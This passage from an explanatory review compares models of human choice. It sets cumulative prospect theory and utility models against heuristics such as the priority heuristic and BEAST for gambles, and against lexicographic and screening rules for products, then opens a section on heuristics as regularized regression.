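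A second experiment used only problems on which the heuristic and CPT disagree. In the hard problems, where the expected values were about equal, the heuristic predicted 62% of choices and CPT 38%. In the easy ones, where one expected value was five or six times the other, CPT predicted 75% and the heuristic 25%. People also compared the gambles attribute by attribute somewhat more often in the hard problems. These results are the best evidence for the defense that people change methods with the difficulty of the choice. But every gamble had a minimum of zero, so the heuristic's first step, which compares minimum outcomes, never decided a choice. A rule that prefers the better chance of winning would have predicted the same choices as the heuristic.

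The screen layout may also affect how people search. People searched within one gamble at a time much more in Johnson's experiment, where a line separated the gambles, than in Pachur's. Pachur and colleagues suggest that the line may have encouraged this.

### What a good CPT fit can mean

Even if CPT fits someone's choices well, that person may not be weighting anything. In *How the twain can meet*, Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017) simulated choices made by each of five heuristics and then fitted CPT to them. CPT reproduced 57% to 95% of the choices, depending on the heuristic and the type of gamble. It reproduced about 69% of the priority heuristic's choices between two-outcome gambles.

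The fitted probability-weighting curves reflected what each heuristic ignores. Minimax uses only the minimum outcomes, and fitting CPT to its choices gave a sharply bent curve, as would be expected from someone who can barely tell a moderate chance from a large one. The priority heuristic uses probabilities only when the minimum outcomes are close, and its curve was less bent in sets of problems where this happened more often. Its choices also appeared risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses, one of the main patterns CPT was built to describe.

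Researchers can still tell the models apart by fitting them to the same choices. In simulations with 180 choices, Pachur and colleagues always identified the model that produced them, even after reversing a third of the choices at random. With 40% reversed, they identified the priority heuristic 94% of the time but cumulative prospect theory (CPT) only 28% of the time. They mostly mistook CPT's choices for guesses.

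They also asked 80 people to choose between gambles with monetary losses and between medicines with possible side effects. The amounts of money matched what each person would pay to avoid the side effects. The fitted weighting curve was more sharply bent for medicines than for money, and resembled the one from minimax. In a direct comparison with expected value, minimax best described 36% of people when they chose between medicines but only 5% when they chose between monetary gambles. About a third of people may therefore have ignored the probabilities of side effects altogether, even though the CPT curve for medicines looks like a distorted sense of probability.

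## Fifty-eight models of risky choice compared on the same people

A fairer test of CPT than the 2006 contests is to fit it to some of a person's choices and see how well it predicts the rest. *Cognitive models of risky choice* (Glöckner and Pachur, 2012) did this with two sessions a week apart. CPT with parameters fitted to each person predicted individual choices better than the heuristics, expected value, and a version of CPT with fixed parameters.

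### The same person a week later

In each session, 64 people made 138 choices between gambles, with outcomes ranging from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200. The experimenters then played out one of the chosen gambles and paid a proportional amount. In the first session, 70 of the problems involved only gains, 30 only losses and 38 both. The second session repeated 38 problems from the first, so people had already answered over a quarter of the test questions. This makes their choices in the test somewhat easier to predict than entirely new ones.

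CPT gives each gamble a score V, but people don't always choose the gamble with the higher score. Researchers usually allow for this with a *logit* rule:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ · (V(A) − V(B))))

The parameter θ measures how closely a person's choices follow the scores. At θ = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either gamble, and at a high θ they nearly always choose the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, each gamble has a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever θ is.

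Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, reanalyzed the data with a version of CPT that has seven parameters per person. When fitted to the first session, both this model and Birnbaum's TAX model, which has four parameters, gave the second session's choices an average probability above 0.5 for every one of the 64 people, so neither had fitted only the noise in the first session.

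The fitted values were far from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates. The median exponent of the value function was 0.52 in the first session and 0.57 in the second, compared with 0.88 in 1992. The median loss-aversion factor was 1.12 and then 1.20, compared with 2.25. The two studies used different weighting curves, which accounts for some of the difference, but a researcher who used the 1992 values would have described these people poorly.

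An individual's parameters can also change. *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) reports on 86 people who took the same kind of test twice, a month apart. The estimates for the group were very stable, but those for a third of the individuals changed significantly.

Two parameters can change together and leave choices almost the same. An exponent of 0.5 gives prizes of $100 and $25 values of 10 and 5, while an exponent of 0.8 gives them values of about 40 and 13. If θ is 0.2 in the first case and 0.037 in the second, the person takes the $100 prize 73% of the time in both. Scheibehenne and Pachur found a correlation of −0.92 between the group averages of these two parameters, so a high exponent with a low θ fit the data almost as well as the reverse.

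Pachur and Kellen (2013), in *Modeling Gain-Loss Asymmetries in Risky Choice*, found a similar ambiguity about losses when they fitted ten versions of CPT to the first session. The standard version can treat losses differently from gains only through its loss-aversion factor, which had a median of 1.40. But the version that did best after a penalty for extra parameters valued gains and losses alike and gave higher probability weights to losses. CPT can therefore predict a person's choices well even when its parameters don't measure what their names suggest.

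### Nineteen data sets and three ways to score

Most comparisons of this kind include only a handful of models. In *The Wisdom of Model Crowds*, He, Analytis and Bhatia (2021) tried to collect every published model of choice between described gambles that they could write as a formula and fit to data. They searched reviews and journals, asked colleagues, and ended up with 58 models, including expected value, expected utility, many versions of CPT and a number of heuristics. They left out models that need simulations to make predictions.

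They then gathered 19 data sets in which each person had made at least 50 choices, always between two gambles with no more than two outcomes each.

| | Gains only | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 12 | 7 |
| People | 343 | 482 |
| Choices | 38,180 | 38,730 |
| Models compared | 58 | 54 |
| Wrong predictions by the best model | about 16% | about 29% |

He and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation. They divided each person's choices into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them, and predicted the tenth. They repeated this until they had predicted every part. For someone who made 60 choices, each round used about 54 to set the parameters and six to test them.

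They scored the predictions in three ways. *Prediction error* is the share of choices for which the model favored the option the person didn't choose. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an option and the actual choice, coded as 1 if the person chose that option and 0 if not. *Log-loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A model does best on the last two when its probabilities match how often people choose each option.

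| Probability given to the person's actual choice | Prediction error | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |

### Where the heuristics landed

Utility models led on both kinds of gambles. When there were only gains, the model with the fewest wrong predictions was a *dual-systems* model, which combines a deliberate evaluation of each gamble with an emotional one. Several versions of CPT were close behind. With log-loss as the measure, the best model for gains was CPT with a weighting curve devised by the economist Drazen Prelec, which in its simplest form is

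w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ = 0.65, this curve gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.13, about the same as Tversky and Kahneman's curve does. When the gambles included losses, two versions of CPT that treat gains and losses differently came first, one with Prelec's curve. TAX also ranked near the top.

The models fell into two clusters, and what separated them was mostly whether they bend payoffs, as a curved utility function does.

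| Average share of wrong predictions | Gains only | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Models that bend payoffs | 17% | 32% |
| Models that don't | 34% | 38% |
| Models that bend probabilities | 21% | 33% |
| Models that don't | 30% | 37% |

All but one of the heuristics belong to the group of models that don't transform payoffs nonlinearly. The exception, the *similarity model*, did better than all the other heuristics. Models that use thresholds or rank outcomes, as heuristics typically do, predicted worse on average than models that don't. The models ranked similarly across data sets, with a median rank correlation of 0.88.

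This is strong evidence against the heuristics as stand-alone predictors of individual choices between gambles. But the comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because a curved utility function has at least one parameter that can be fitted to each person, while a heuristic with fixed thresholds predicts the same choices for everybody. Some of the gap may therefore come from fitting each person rather than from the curve itself. He and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the contribution of each component, because published models combine the components in only some of the possible ways.

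The gambles also matter. About three-quarters of the people in the gains-only data came from experiments by the psychologist Neil Stewart and colleagues, in which each gamble had only one prize. When neither prize is certain, both gambles have a worst outcome of zero, so the first step of the priority heuristic, which compares their worst outcomes, can't distinguish them.

Heuristics did reasonably well in one experiment by Pachur and others, published in 2018. One of them was the *equiprobable* rule, which ignores the probabilities and averages the outcomes. In some of the problems, people could accept or reject a gamble with equal odds of winning and losing. The rule is correct to treat those outcomes as equally likely, so it makes the same choices as many utility models while using fewer parameters.

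No model was best for everyone, and many of the 58 were the best predictor for at least 2% of the people. Progress has been slow since the 1950s. In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards proposed a utility model that transforms both payoffs and probabilities, and it predicted better than the original prospect theory of 1979. For gambles with losses, the next big improvement came from models such as CPT and TAX.

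### Averaging the models

Since different models suited different people, He and colleagues tried combining them. Suppose three models give a man a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of taking a gamble, and he takes it. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.49, which average 0.18. The average of their predictions is 67%, which scores only 0.11. An averaged prediction never has a worse Brier score than the models' average score, but it can do worse than the best model.

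For gains, a plain average of all the models did worse than the best single model. Averages that gave more weight to useful models did better. One of these, the *contribution crowd*, weights each model by how much worse the average would fit the training data without it, and drops models that don't help. The table shows how often this crowd predicted a person's choices better than the best single model did, with ties split evenly.

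| Measure | Gains only | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 72% of people | 88% |
| Brier score | 64% | 73% |
| Prediction error | 49% | 58% |

Averaging therefore mainly improved the predicted probabilities. It had less effect on which option the prediction favored, and for gains it didn't increase the number of people whose choices the prediction got right more often.

He and colleagues also tried choosing one model for each person, which is closer to how researchers classify people as users of a particular heuristic. They picked the model with the lowest *Akaike information criterion* on the training data:

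AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the probability of the person's choices under the fitted model. An extra parameter is justified only if it makes the choices at least 2.7 times as probable. Even with this penalty, choosing a model for each person predicted worse than using the best overall model for everyone. With 50 to 150 choices per person, chance had too much influence on which of the 58 models ranked first. The adaptive toolbox faces the same problem, because even if people use different rules, a researcher may predict their choices better with one model for everyone than by trying to identify each person's rule.

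Every model except random guessing got some weight in the contribution crowd, so the heuristics added something. But removing all the models with thresholds, or all those that rank outcomes, did not significantly change the crowd's accuracy, while removing those that transform payoffs nonlinearly made the crowd much less accurate.

### A reanalysis, and a model that samples

He and colleagues had excluded models that need simulations, including BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), versions of which had won two public prediction competitions. Agassi and Plonsky (2024) added BEAST to the comparison in *Beyond analytic bounds*. Plonsky had helped to develop BEAST, so this isn't a neutral test, but they used the same procedure and the same division of the choices into ten parts.

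Agassi and Plonsky first found that four of the 19 data sets were faulty. In three of them, all from one experiment in the 2018 paper by Pachur and others, the problem labels didn't match the gambles people had seen. He and colleagues had reported that heuristics did best in an experiment from that same paper, so those results may not hold once the error is corrected. In the fourth data set, people had answered many of the questions twice, so the same question could appear in both the training and test data, which rewards memorizing answers. Agassi and Plonsky recalculated the scores of all 58 models without these four data sets, and CPT with Prelec's curve still came first for both kinds of gambles.

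BEAST works quite differently from CPT. It predicts that a person will choose gamble A over gamble B if

[EV(A) − EV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

EV is the expected value, e is random error, and ST is the average of a few outcomes the person imagines. The idea is that people treat a new choice like past situations that resemble it, including some in which the stated odds were wrong or didn't matter. The person generates each imagined outcome with one of four sampling tools. The table shows how each tool applies to a choice between $30 for sure and a gamble with a 40% chance of $100 and a 60% chance of nothing.

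| Tool | What the person imagines | How often one draw favors the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | An outcome drawn with the stated probabilities | 40% |
| Uniform | Any of the outcomes, all equally likely | 50% |
| Sign | Only whether the outcome is a gain, a loss or nothing | Never |
| Contingent pessimism | The worst outcome | Never |

The gamble has the higher expected value, $40. But 60% of the time, a person who goes by a single unbiased draw will prefer the sure $30. With 20 draws, the gamble's average exceeds $30 about 75% of the time. Small samples can therefore make people look risk averse even when they value every dollar equally.

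The person also imagines both gambles under similar luck, so a good draw for one tends to come with a good draw for the other. This makes the model sensitive to *regret*, the difference between what a gamble pays and what the other would have paid. In CPT, a gamble's score doesn't depend on the alternative. Agassi and Plonsky note that Peterson and colleagues, who searched for theories of choice in 2021 using machine learning and large-scale experiments, also considered dependence on the alternative important for prediction.

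Contingent pessimism comes from the priority heuristic. Whether a person imagines the worst outcomes depends on the ratio between those outcomes and on a personal threshold. Three of the four tools are themselves heuristics. The uniform tool leaves out the probabilities, the sign tool leaves out the amounts, and contingent pessimism uses only the worst outcomes. BEAST mixes these three at random with unbiased sampling, the fourth tool, whereas a lexicographic rule would apply them in a fixed order.

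In the reanalysis, BEAST did reasonably well on gambles with losses but poorly on gambles with only gains. Its developers had built it for a much wider range of tasks and kept it rigid to avoid overfitting. For example, it assumes that people are equally likely to use each of the three biased tools, and it always gives expected values the same weight as imagined outcomes. Agassi and Plonsky therefore made a more flexible version, AdaBEAST, which estimates how often people use each tool and drops the expected-value term. A person who takes many unbiased samples can still approximate the expected value.

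AdaBEAST ranked fifth on gambles with losses and tenth on gains. Its Brier score was worse than CPT's by 0.0054 on gambles with losses and by 0.0029 on gains, and only the first difference was statistically significant. It was the only top model that bends neither payoffs nor probabilities, so a model can predict well without bending either. Its uniform tool treats a 5% chance like a 50% chance, which could be seen as an extreme way of bending a probability. Agassi and Plonsky reply that the tool doesn't use the probability at all and works the same way when the person doesn't know it.

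CPT's lead may also be weak evidence of how people choose. Agassi and Plonsky cite a 2023 analysis by the economists Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang, who concluded that CPT is flexible enough to predict almost any pattern of choices well, given enough data. The exceptions are patterns in which people choose a gamble that gives them a worse chance of reaching every amount than the other gamble does. This fits the simulations in which CPT reproduced many of the choices made by heuristics.

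### Random problems and new people

The ranking of models depends on which problems are used. Pachur and colleagues had already found that the priority heuristic and CPT swapped ranks when the problems changed from hard to easy. The original BEAST did especially badly on Stewart's experiments, which used gambles selected to show that the choice of problems can predictably change people's behavior. CPT's flexibility helps in those experiments because the model can adapt to each person's reaction to a particular set of gambles.

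Only two of the remaining 15 data sets consisted entirely of randomly drawn problems, and AdaBEAST predicted better than all 58 other models in both. The two data sets together include only 90 people and about 5,200 choices. One comes from the 2017 paper that introduced BEAST, so it is less independent than the other. Random problems aren't necessarily realistic, but a researcher can't select them, even unintentionally, to suit one theory.

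Agassi and Plonsky also tested each model on people whose earlier choices it had not seen. They predicted a new person's choice by averaging the model's predictions for everyone else who had faced the same problem. In this test, BEAST and AdaBEAST were among the top three models on gambles with losses, with Brier scores less than 0.002 worse than CPT's. On gains, *salience theory*, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that stand out, did best, and AdaBEAST's score was 0.0021 worse. None of these differences was statistically significant.

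Much of CPT's advantage therefore came from information about the individual. That helps a doctor predict whether a particular patient will take a medicine, but it doesn't help a government predict how the public will react to a new tax. Even this test used other people from the same experiment, so the fitted models could still reflect how that experiment's choice problems affected people's choices.

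### The prediction competitions

Public competitions are a stricter test because research teams build their models from one published set of choices and then predict choices they haven't seen. Erev and colleagues ran the first of these contests on gambles in 2010. According to He and colleagues, the most successful entries in this series have combined several strategies or models.

The 2015 and 2018 competitions covered a wider range of tasks than the 58-model study. Some gambles had many outcomes or unknown probabilities, and in some tasks people chose repeatedly and saw the results. The organizers drew the test problems at random from a large space and gave them to new people. Variants of BEAST won in both years. Teams entered three versions of CPT in 2015, and the best had 187% of BEAST's error. Nobody entered CPT in 2018, so the organizers fitted it themselves to the choices between described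 gambles, and its error was about twice BEAST's.

It may seem odd that CPT did so much worse here when it was level with BEAST at predicting new people in the reanalysis. The different problems explain some of this, but so does the scoring. The competitions asked for the share of people who would choose each option, while the reanalysis scored individual choices. If a share q of people choose A and a model predicts p, its average squared error on individuals is

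q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Suppose 70% of people choose A. A model that predicts 60% has a squared error of 0.01 on the share, and a model that predicts 50% has an error of 0.04, four times as large. On individual choices, their errors are 0.22 and 0.25, so the second is only about 14% larger. The relative difference shrinks because the first part of the formula adds 0.21 to both errors.

The main comparisons between gambles therefore differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

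| Test | CPT's parameters | What the models predict | People | Problems | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 contests | Borrowed | Majority choices | New | Published sets, one of them random | Priority heuristic |
| Glöckner and Pachur | Fitted to each person | Individual choices | Known | Published sets | CPT |
| He and colleagues | Fitted to each person | Individual choices | Known | Mostly handpicked | CPT and similar utility models |
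| Agassi and Plonsky, second test | Fitted to other people, predictions averaged | Individual choices | New | Mostly handpicked | CPT or salience theory, with AdaBEAST about level |
| 2015 and 2018 competitions | Fitted to other people | Share choosing each option | New | Random | Variants of BEAST |

The priority heuristic clearly won only once, in a test where CPT used parameters fitted to other data and the models predicted which option most people chose. The competitions also tested models on new people, but the winning models mixed several rules.

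### Errors and the limits of prediction

Heuristics had another disadvantage in the 58-model study. A utility model's scores show how close a choice is, so the logit rule can give the favored option a probability of 95% in an easy choice and 55% in a close one. Most heuristics only produce a predicted option, so He and colleagues gave them a constant error rate. Each of these heuristics therefore gives its predicted option the same probability in every choice.

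Suppose a heuristic correctly predicts 95% of a woman's easy choices and 65% of her hard ones, and she makes equal numbers of each. With a constant error rate of 20%, its log-loss is 0.50. With separate error rates of 5% for easy choices and 35% for hard ones, its log-loss would be 0.42, although it would predict the same options. Defenders of heuristics could reasonably ask for an error rate that depends on the difficulty of the choice, measured for example by how many steps the heuristic needs. But the constant error rate can't explain why heuristics also did badly on prediction error, which depends only on which option a model favors.

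A fair comparison also needs to show the best score any model could achieve. People often answer the same question differently when they see it again. If they make mistakes about 11% of the time, as Birnbaum estimated for one choice, even a perfect theory of their preferences will wrongly predict about 11% of their answers. If people reversed a quarter of their answers when asked again, Birnbaum's formula would put this minimum error rate at about 15%.

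The best model's 16% error on gains might therefore be close to the limit, or there might be much left to explain. He and colleagues warn against concluding from the 29% error on gambles with losses that losses make people harder to predict, because these data sets may contain more choices between nearly equally attractive options. The contribution crowd's better probabilities show that the best single model missed something predictable, but to measure the limit itself, researchers need people to answer the same questions twice. They must keep both answers on the same side of the split between training and test data.

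## Which products shoppers consider: screening rules against additive models

A choice between two gambles involves a handful of numbers, but Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, found more than 6,000 tablet computers for sale on Amazon, with a menu for narrowing them down by features such as screen size and weight. Presumably no shopper scores them all, so marketing researchers often divide a purchase into two stages. A shopper first screens the products down to a few, called the *consideration set*, and then compares those more carefully. Jedidi and Kohli cite think-aloud studies and shoppers' own reports as evidence that people screen, especially when there are many products or the purchase is unfamiliar.

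If this is right, heuristics and utility models could each describe a different part of the same purchase.

### Four phones, five rules

The utility model in this field is the *additive part-worth model*. It gives each level of each feature some points, called a part-worth, and adds up a product's points. Researchers estimate the part-worths by *conjoint analysis*, in which people rank, rate or choose among made-up products.

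Suppose a store sells four phones:

| Phone | Price | Small | Flips open | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $99 | no | no | no |
| B | $299 | yes | yes | no |
| C | $299 | yes | no | yes |
| D | $499 | yes | yes | yes |

The phones that get considered depend on the shopper's rule:

| Rule | Example | Phones left |
|---|---|---|
| *Conjunctive*: pass every test | At most $299 and small | B, C |
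| *Disjunctive*: pass at least one test | Costs $99 or has a keyboard | A, C, D |
| *Lexicographic*: rank on one feature, break ties with the next | Lower price, then flip; keep the top two | A, B |
| *Elimination by aspects*: drop products one test at a time until one is left | Drop $499 phones, then large ones, then those that don't flip | B |
| *Additive*: reach a total score | At least 8 points | B, C, D |

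The additive shopper gives 5, 3 and 1 points for the three prices from lowest to highest, 2 for a small phone, 3 for a flip and 4 for a keyboard. The totals are 5, 8, 9 and 10, so this shopper buys phone D. A shopper with the same part-worths who first applies the conjunctive screen rules out D and buys C. D's manufacturer could never win over this second shopper by adding features, because the screen excludes D on price.

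Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) describe a conjunctive screen followed by an additive comparison as one of several ways shoppers cope with hundreds of products or at least 50 features.

An *aspect* is a yes-or-no property such as "costs $499". In psychologist Amos Tversky's original 1972 version of elimination by aspects, the shopper picks the next aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked. Most of the comparisons below use a fixed order instead.

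### Weights that imitate a rule

As with the apartments earlier, an additive model makes the same choices as a lexicographic rule if its weights fall steeply enough. A shopper might check, in order, that a phone doesn't cost $499, is small, flips open and has a keyboard. If these aspects have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, phone B scores 1.75, C 1.625, A 1 and D 0.875. Kohli and colleagues compare such scores to binary numbers. The four phones become 1110, 1101, 1000 and 0111, and the first digit that differs between any two determines which phone ranks higher.

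This creates an *identification problem*, because a shopper whose choices an additive model predicts well may still be following a lexicographic rule.

Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, dealt with this by limiting how steep the weights could be. They required that no aspect's weight be more than q times any other's:

wᵢ ≤ q · wⱼ for every pair of aspects i and j

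The parameter q limits the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. With q = 1, all weights are equal, as in tallying. With no limit, the model can fully reproduce any lexicographic order, which requires a ratio of 8 to 1 for four aspects and 32,768 to 1 for 16. Yee and colleagues mostly used q = 4 because in simulations this limit separated shoppers who made trade-offs from those who followed a lexicographic rule.

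The limit also excludes some people who make trade-offs. Someone with weights of 10, 6, 5 and 1 would give up the most important aspect to get the next two, since 6 + 5 is more than 10, but the ratio of 10 to 1 exceeds the limit. So when a lexicographic rule predicts better than the limited model, the reason may be only that some aspects matter much more to people than others.

### The smartphone contest

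Yee and colleagues tested 339 students at two universities on 32 smartphones. The phones differed in brand, carrier, price, operating system, size, keyboard and whether they flipped open, which made 16 aspects in all. About half the students ranked all 32 phones. The others first clicked on the phones they would seriously consider, six or seven on average, and ranked only those. After a short intelligence test to clear their memory, everyone ranked two new sets of four phones.

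The lexicographic model could put the 16 aspects in any order and use each one either to accept or to eliminate phones. A stricter version had to finish with one feature, such as brand, before going on to the next. Yee and colleagues estimated the additive model with *hierarchical Bayes*, which pulls each person's part-worths toward the group's average, and with linear programming, which fits each person separately. Neither method limited the weights. The hit rate is how often a model predicted a student's favorite in a new set of four. Guessing would get 25%.

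| Model | Pairs right, original phones | Pairs right, new phones | Hit rate, new phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, by aspect | 95.5% | 74.5% | 59.7% |
| Lexicographic, by whole feature | 82.6% | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Additive, hierarchical Bayes | 87.1% | 74.3% | 54.9% |
| Additive, linear programming | 96.9% | 73.7% | 54.9% |

The lexicographic model by aspect and the additive models were about equally good at predicting which of two new phones a student would prefer. The lexicographic model had a significantly better hit rate, correctly predicting the favorite in about one more set out of every 20. The stricter version of the lexicographic model did much worse, which makes sense if a student can refuse to pay $499 without caring much about the difference between $99 and $299. Avoiding the $499 price was among the first three steps in the fitted rules for almost half of the students,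 a far larger share than for any step involving brand or carrier.

For individual students, the result depends on whether the rival model has a limit. The lexicographic model predicted pairs better than the additive model with q = 4 for 56% of students and worse for 43%. Compared with hierarchical Bayes, which had no limit, it did at least as well for only 49%. Kohli and colleagues later cited this study as showing that about two-thirds of people used lexicographic rules, but Yee and colleagues claimed only that people rank phones *as if* they followed one kind of rule or the other.

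On the two-stage view, lexicographic rules should predict especially well for the students who chose a consideration set, but their advantage appeared only among those who ranked all 32 phones. The lexicographic model predicted better than the limited additive model for 62% of the students who ranked every phone. Among those who chose a consideration set first, the figure was 50%, and the two models were equally accurate on average. The amount of data may explain some of this difference, since a full ranking gives 496 ordered pairs and a consideration set with its ranking gave about 183. The test is also weak evidence of how the students screened, because ranking four phones is more like comparing finalists than screening a whole shelf.

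### Computers and skiing jackets

Yee and colleagues also reanalyzed an older survey in which 201 people rated 16 computers with 13 yes-or-no features, then rated four new ones. In 2009, other researchers ran a similar comparison with 142 people, mostly business students at a German university. Each person ranked and rated 18 skiing jackets that differed on six features. The researchers fitted the models to 16 jackets, tested them on pairs that included at least one of the other two, and repeated this for all 153 ways of leaving two out. The table shows the share of new pairs that each model got right, with no limit on the additive weights. For the jackets, the rare ties count as right.

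| Products | Task | Lexicographic | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Ranking, some after considering | 74.5% | 74.3% |
| Computers | Rating | 79.0% | 82.7% |
| Skiing jackets | Ranking | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| Skiing jackets | Rating | 79.7% | 84.8% |

On this measure, the additive model scores higher in three comparisons and ties in the other. It scored higher for the jackets even with ordinary regression, a less powerful method than hierarchical Bayes. With the limit of q = 4, its score on the computers falls from 82.7% to 66.4%, well below the lexicographic model's. A researcher who reported only the limited version would reach the opposite conclusion about them.

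The researchers who ran the jacket contest suggest that people had less need to simplify because the task involved fewer products and features. The computer results count against the part about features, because the computers had 13 features and the additive model still did better. The number of products may not matter much either. When Yee and colleagues gave another 86 students only 16 phones to consider and rank, the lexicographic model did no better or worse relative to the limited additive model than it had with 32 phones.

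Whether people rank or rate products has a clearer effect. Ranking puts products side by side, so they are easy to compare on one feature, while rating means judging each product alone. The lexicographic model trailed by 2.6 points when people ranked the jackets and by 5.1 when they rated them.

The lexicographic model still predicted better for 35% of people in the jacket ranking and 25% in the rating. Of the 50 people it described better in the ranking, only 16 were also in that group for the rating, close to the 13 or so expected by chance. So knowing which model fit a person better in one task barely helps predict which fit better in the other. People may have switched rules between tasks, as the adaptive toolbox predicts, or the difference between the models may be too small to measure reliably for one person. Expertise didn't identify the lexicographic shoppers either, since the additive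 model also better predicted the answers of 27 active skiing instructors.

Other evidence for lexicographic shopping comes from how well models fit people's judgments. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, concluded that two-thirds of people used some lexicographic rule to judge personal computers, though only one in five used the standard one. In a related 2004 analysis, described by Yee and colleagues, steep weights fitted no significantly worse than unrestricted ones for 67% of 69 people. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence, because one person's answers about a few products may be too little data to reveal a real difference.

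Lexicographic rules did better with tablets. Kohli and colleagues found that their rules predicted choices substantially better than a logit model, the usual form of the additive model for choices. These rules also predicted better than lexicographic rules found with two simpler search methods, so a lexicographic model can do badly because a researcher failed to find the best order of aspects. That can't explain the result for jackets, where the search method was guaranteed to find the best-fitting order.

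### Inferring a screen from choices

Researchers often know only what people chose, and have to infer what they considered. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, built both stages into one model and fitted it to choices among cameras. In the model, a person never chooses a camera that fails their screen, and compares the rest additively, with some random error. They estimated that 92% of people screened on at least one feature. Yee and colleagues report that 58% screened on one feature, 33% on two and 2% on three. Conjunctive screens fitted the choices better than disjunctive ones.

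Here too, screening rules are hard to distinguish from additive models. In a logit model, a feature that lowers a camera's utility by 5 points leaves it with a 0.7% chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal one, while a screening rule leaves it with no chance. Telling the two apart would take hundreds of choices, and people in these surveys make far fewer. The 92% therefore estimates how many people have some feature they almost never accept, and we can't conclude from it that they ignored the camera's other features.

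Marketing researchers later compared the two-stage model, which includes screening, with a purely additive model on three real data sets, and the two-stage model predicted better. Allowing maximum as well as minimum acceptable values made almost no further difference, though people did seem to apply both limits to prices.

People don't seem to choose a product by eliminating all the others. Gilbride and Allenby (2006), in *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, used a commercial survey to compare elimination by aspects with a model in which people screen out some products and then weigh all the features of the rest. The second model did better than elimination by aspects and about as well as conjunctive screening.

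Elimination by aspects and the additive model make different predictions when a store adds a near-copy of a product. Suppose a shopper is equally likely to buy phone A or phone B, and the store adds B in another color that the shopper doesn't care about. A logit model gives all three the same score, so A's chance falls from a half to a third. In Tversky's version of elimination by aspects, the shopper first picks either the aspect that only A has or the one that both versions of B share, so A keeps its chance of a half and the two Bs divide the rest.

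*Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) shows that the logit model is a special case of elimination by aspects, Tversky's random screening rule. The two models coincide when no two products share an aspect. An additive model with unrestricted weights can also reproduce a fixed lexicographic order, so each family, screening rules and additive models, includes part of the other. Which family predicts better therefore depends partly on which one the researcher restricts.

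### Searching through very many rules

Finding even a simple rule for a shopper could mean searching about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ candidates, the number of ways to order sixteen aspects when each can be used to accept or eliminate products. Yee and colleagues avoided searching them all by noticing that the number of mistakes an aspect adds depends on which aspects come before it, not on their order. Their program builds up the best order for each of the 65,536 subsets of aspects and takes about two seconds per person.

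A search this thorough can also find rules that fit by chance. In the smartphone contest, the lexicographic model's accuracy on pairs fell 21 points from the original phones to the new ones. The additive model's accuracy fell 23 points when estimated with linear programming, but only 13 with hierarchical Bayes. Some of the drop comes from the change of task, but the lexicographic model was not especially resistant to overfitting.

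The danger is greater with rules that join several "and" clauses by "or", called *disjunctions of conjunctions*. For example, a shopper might consider a phone if it is small and flips open, or if it has a keyboard and costs at most $299. Conjunctive and disjunctive screens are both special cases. With no limit on the number of clauses, a computer can match any consideration set perfectly by listing all the features of each considered phone in a separate clause. Such a rule would reject any new phone whose features did not exactly match those of a phone already considered.

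Shorter clauses reduce the danger. With 16 yes-or-no aspects, a clause can require, forbid or ignore each one, which gives about 43 million possible clauses. If a clause can mention at most two aspects, only 512 remain.

John Hauser and colleagues applied such limits in 2010 to predict which GPS devices people would consider. They allowed only rules with a few short clauses, reasoning that shoppers wouldn't use complicated ones. Because most people reject most products, a model can get a high hit rate by predicting that they will consider nothing. In the smartphone contest, where students considered about a fifth of the phones, such a model would have been right about 80% of the time. Hauser and colleagues therefore also measured how much information each model's predictions gave about the consideration set. On both measures, the short rules predicted new consideration sets better than ten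 other methods, including additive models. This is better evidence about screening than the phone and jacket contests, because people in the test were deciding what to consider instead of ranking a few finalists.

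## Simple rules as extreme cases of regularized regression

Regularized regression pulls its weights toward simple values, which guards against overfitting, as Hauser and colleagues' limit on clauses does. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that certain regularized regressions turn into tallying or take-the-best as this pull becomes infinitely strong. In their simulations, regressions with a moderate pull generally predicted better than either heuristic.

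### Regression with a penalty

Suppose the task is to say which of two houses sold for more. For each cue, let x be 1 if the cue favors the left house, −1 if it favors the right one, and 0 if it favors neither. Let y be 1 if the left house is the correct answer and −1 if the right one is. Ordinary regression picks the weights w that minimize the squared error over the training pairs:

Σ (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − … − wₘxₘ)²

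For a new pair, it chooses the left house if the weighted sum of the cues is positive. With a single cue that is right R times and wrong W times, the best weight is

w = (R − W) / (R + W) = 2v − 1

where v is the cue's validity. Cue validities are therefore regression weights estimated one cue at a time, on a different scale.

*Ridge regression* adds a penalty for large weights, and minimizes

Σ (y − w₁x₁ − … − wₘxₘ)² + θ · (w₁² + … + wₘ²)

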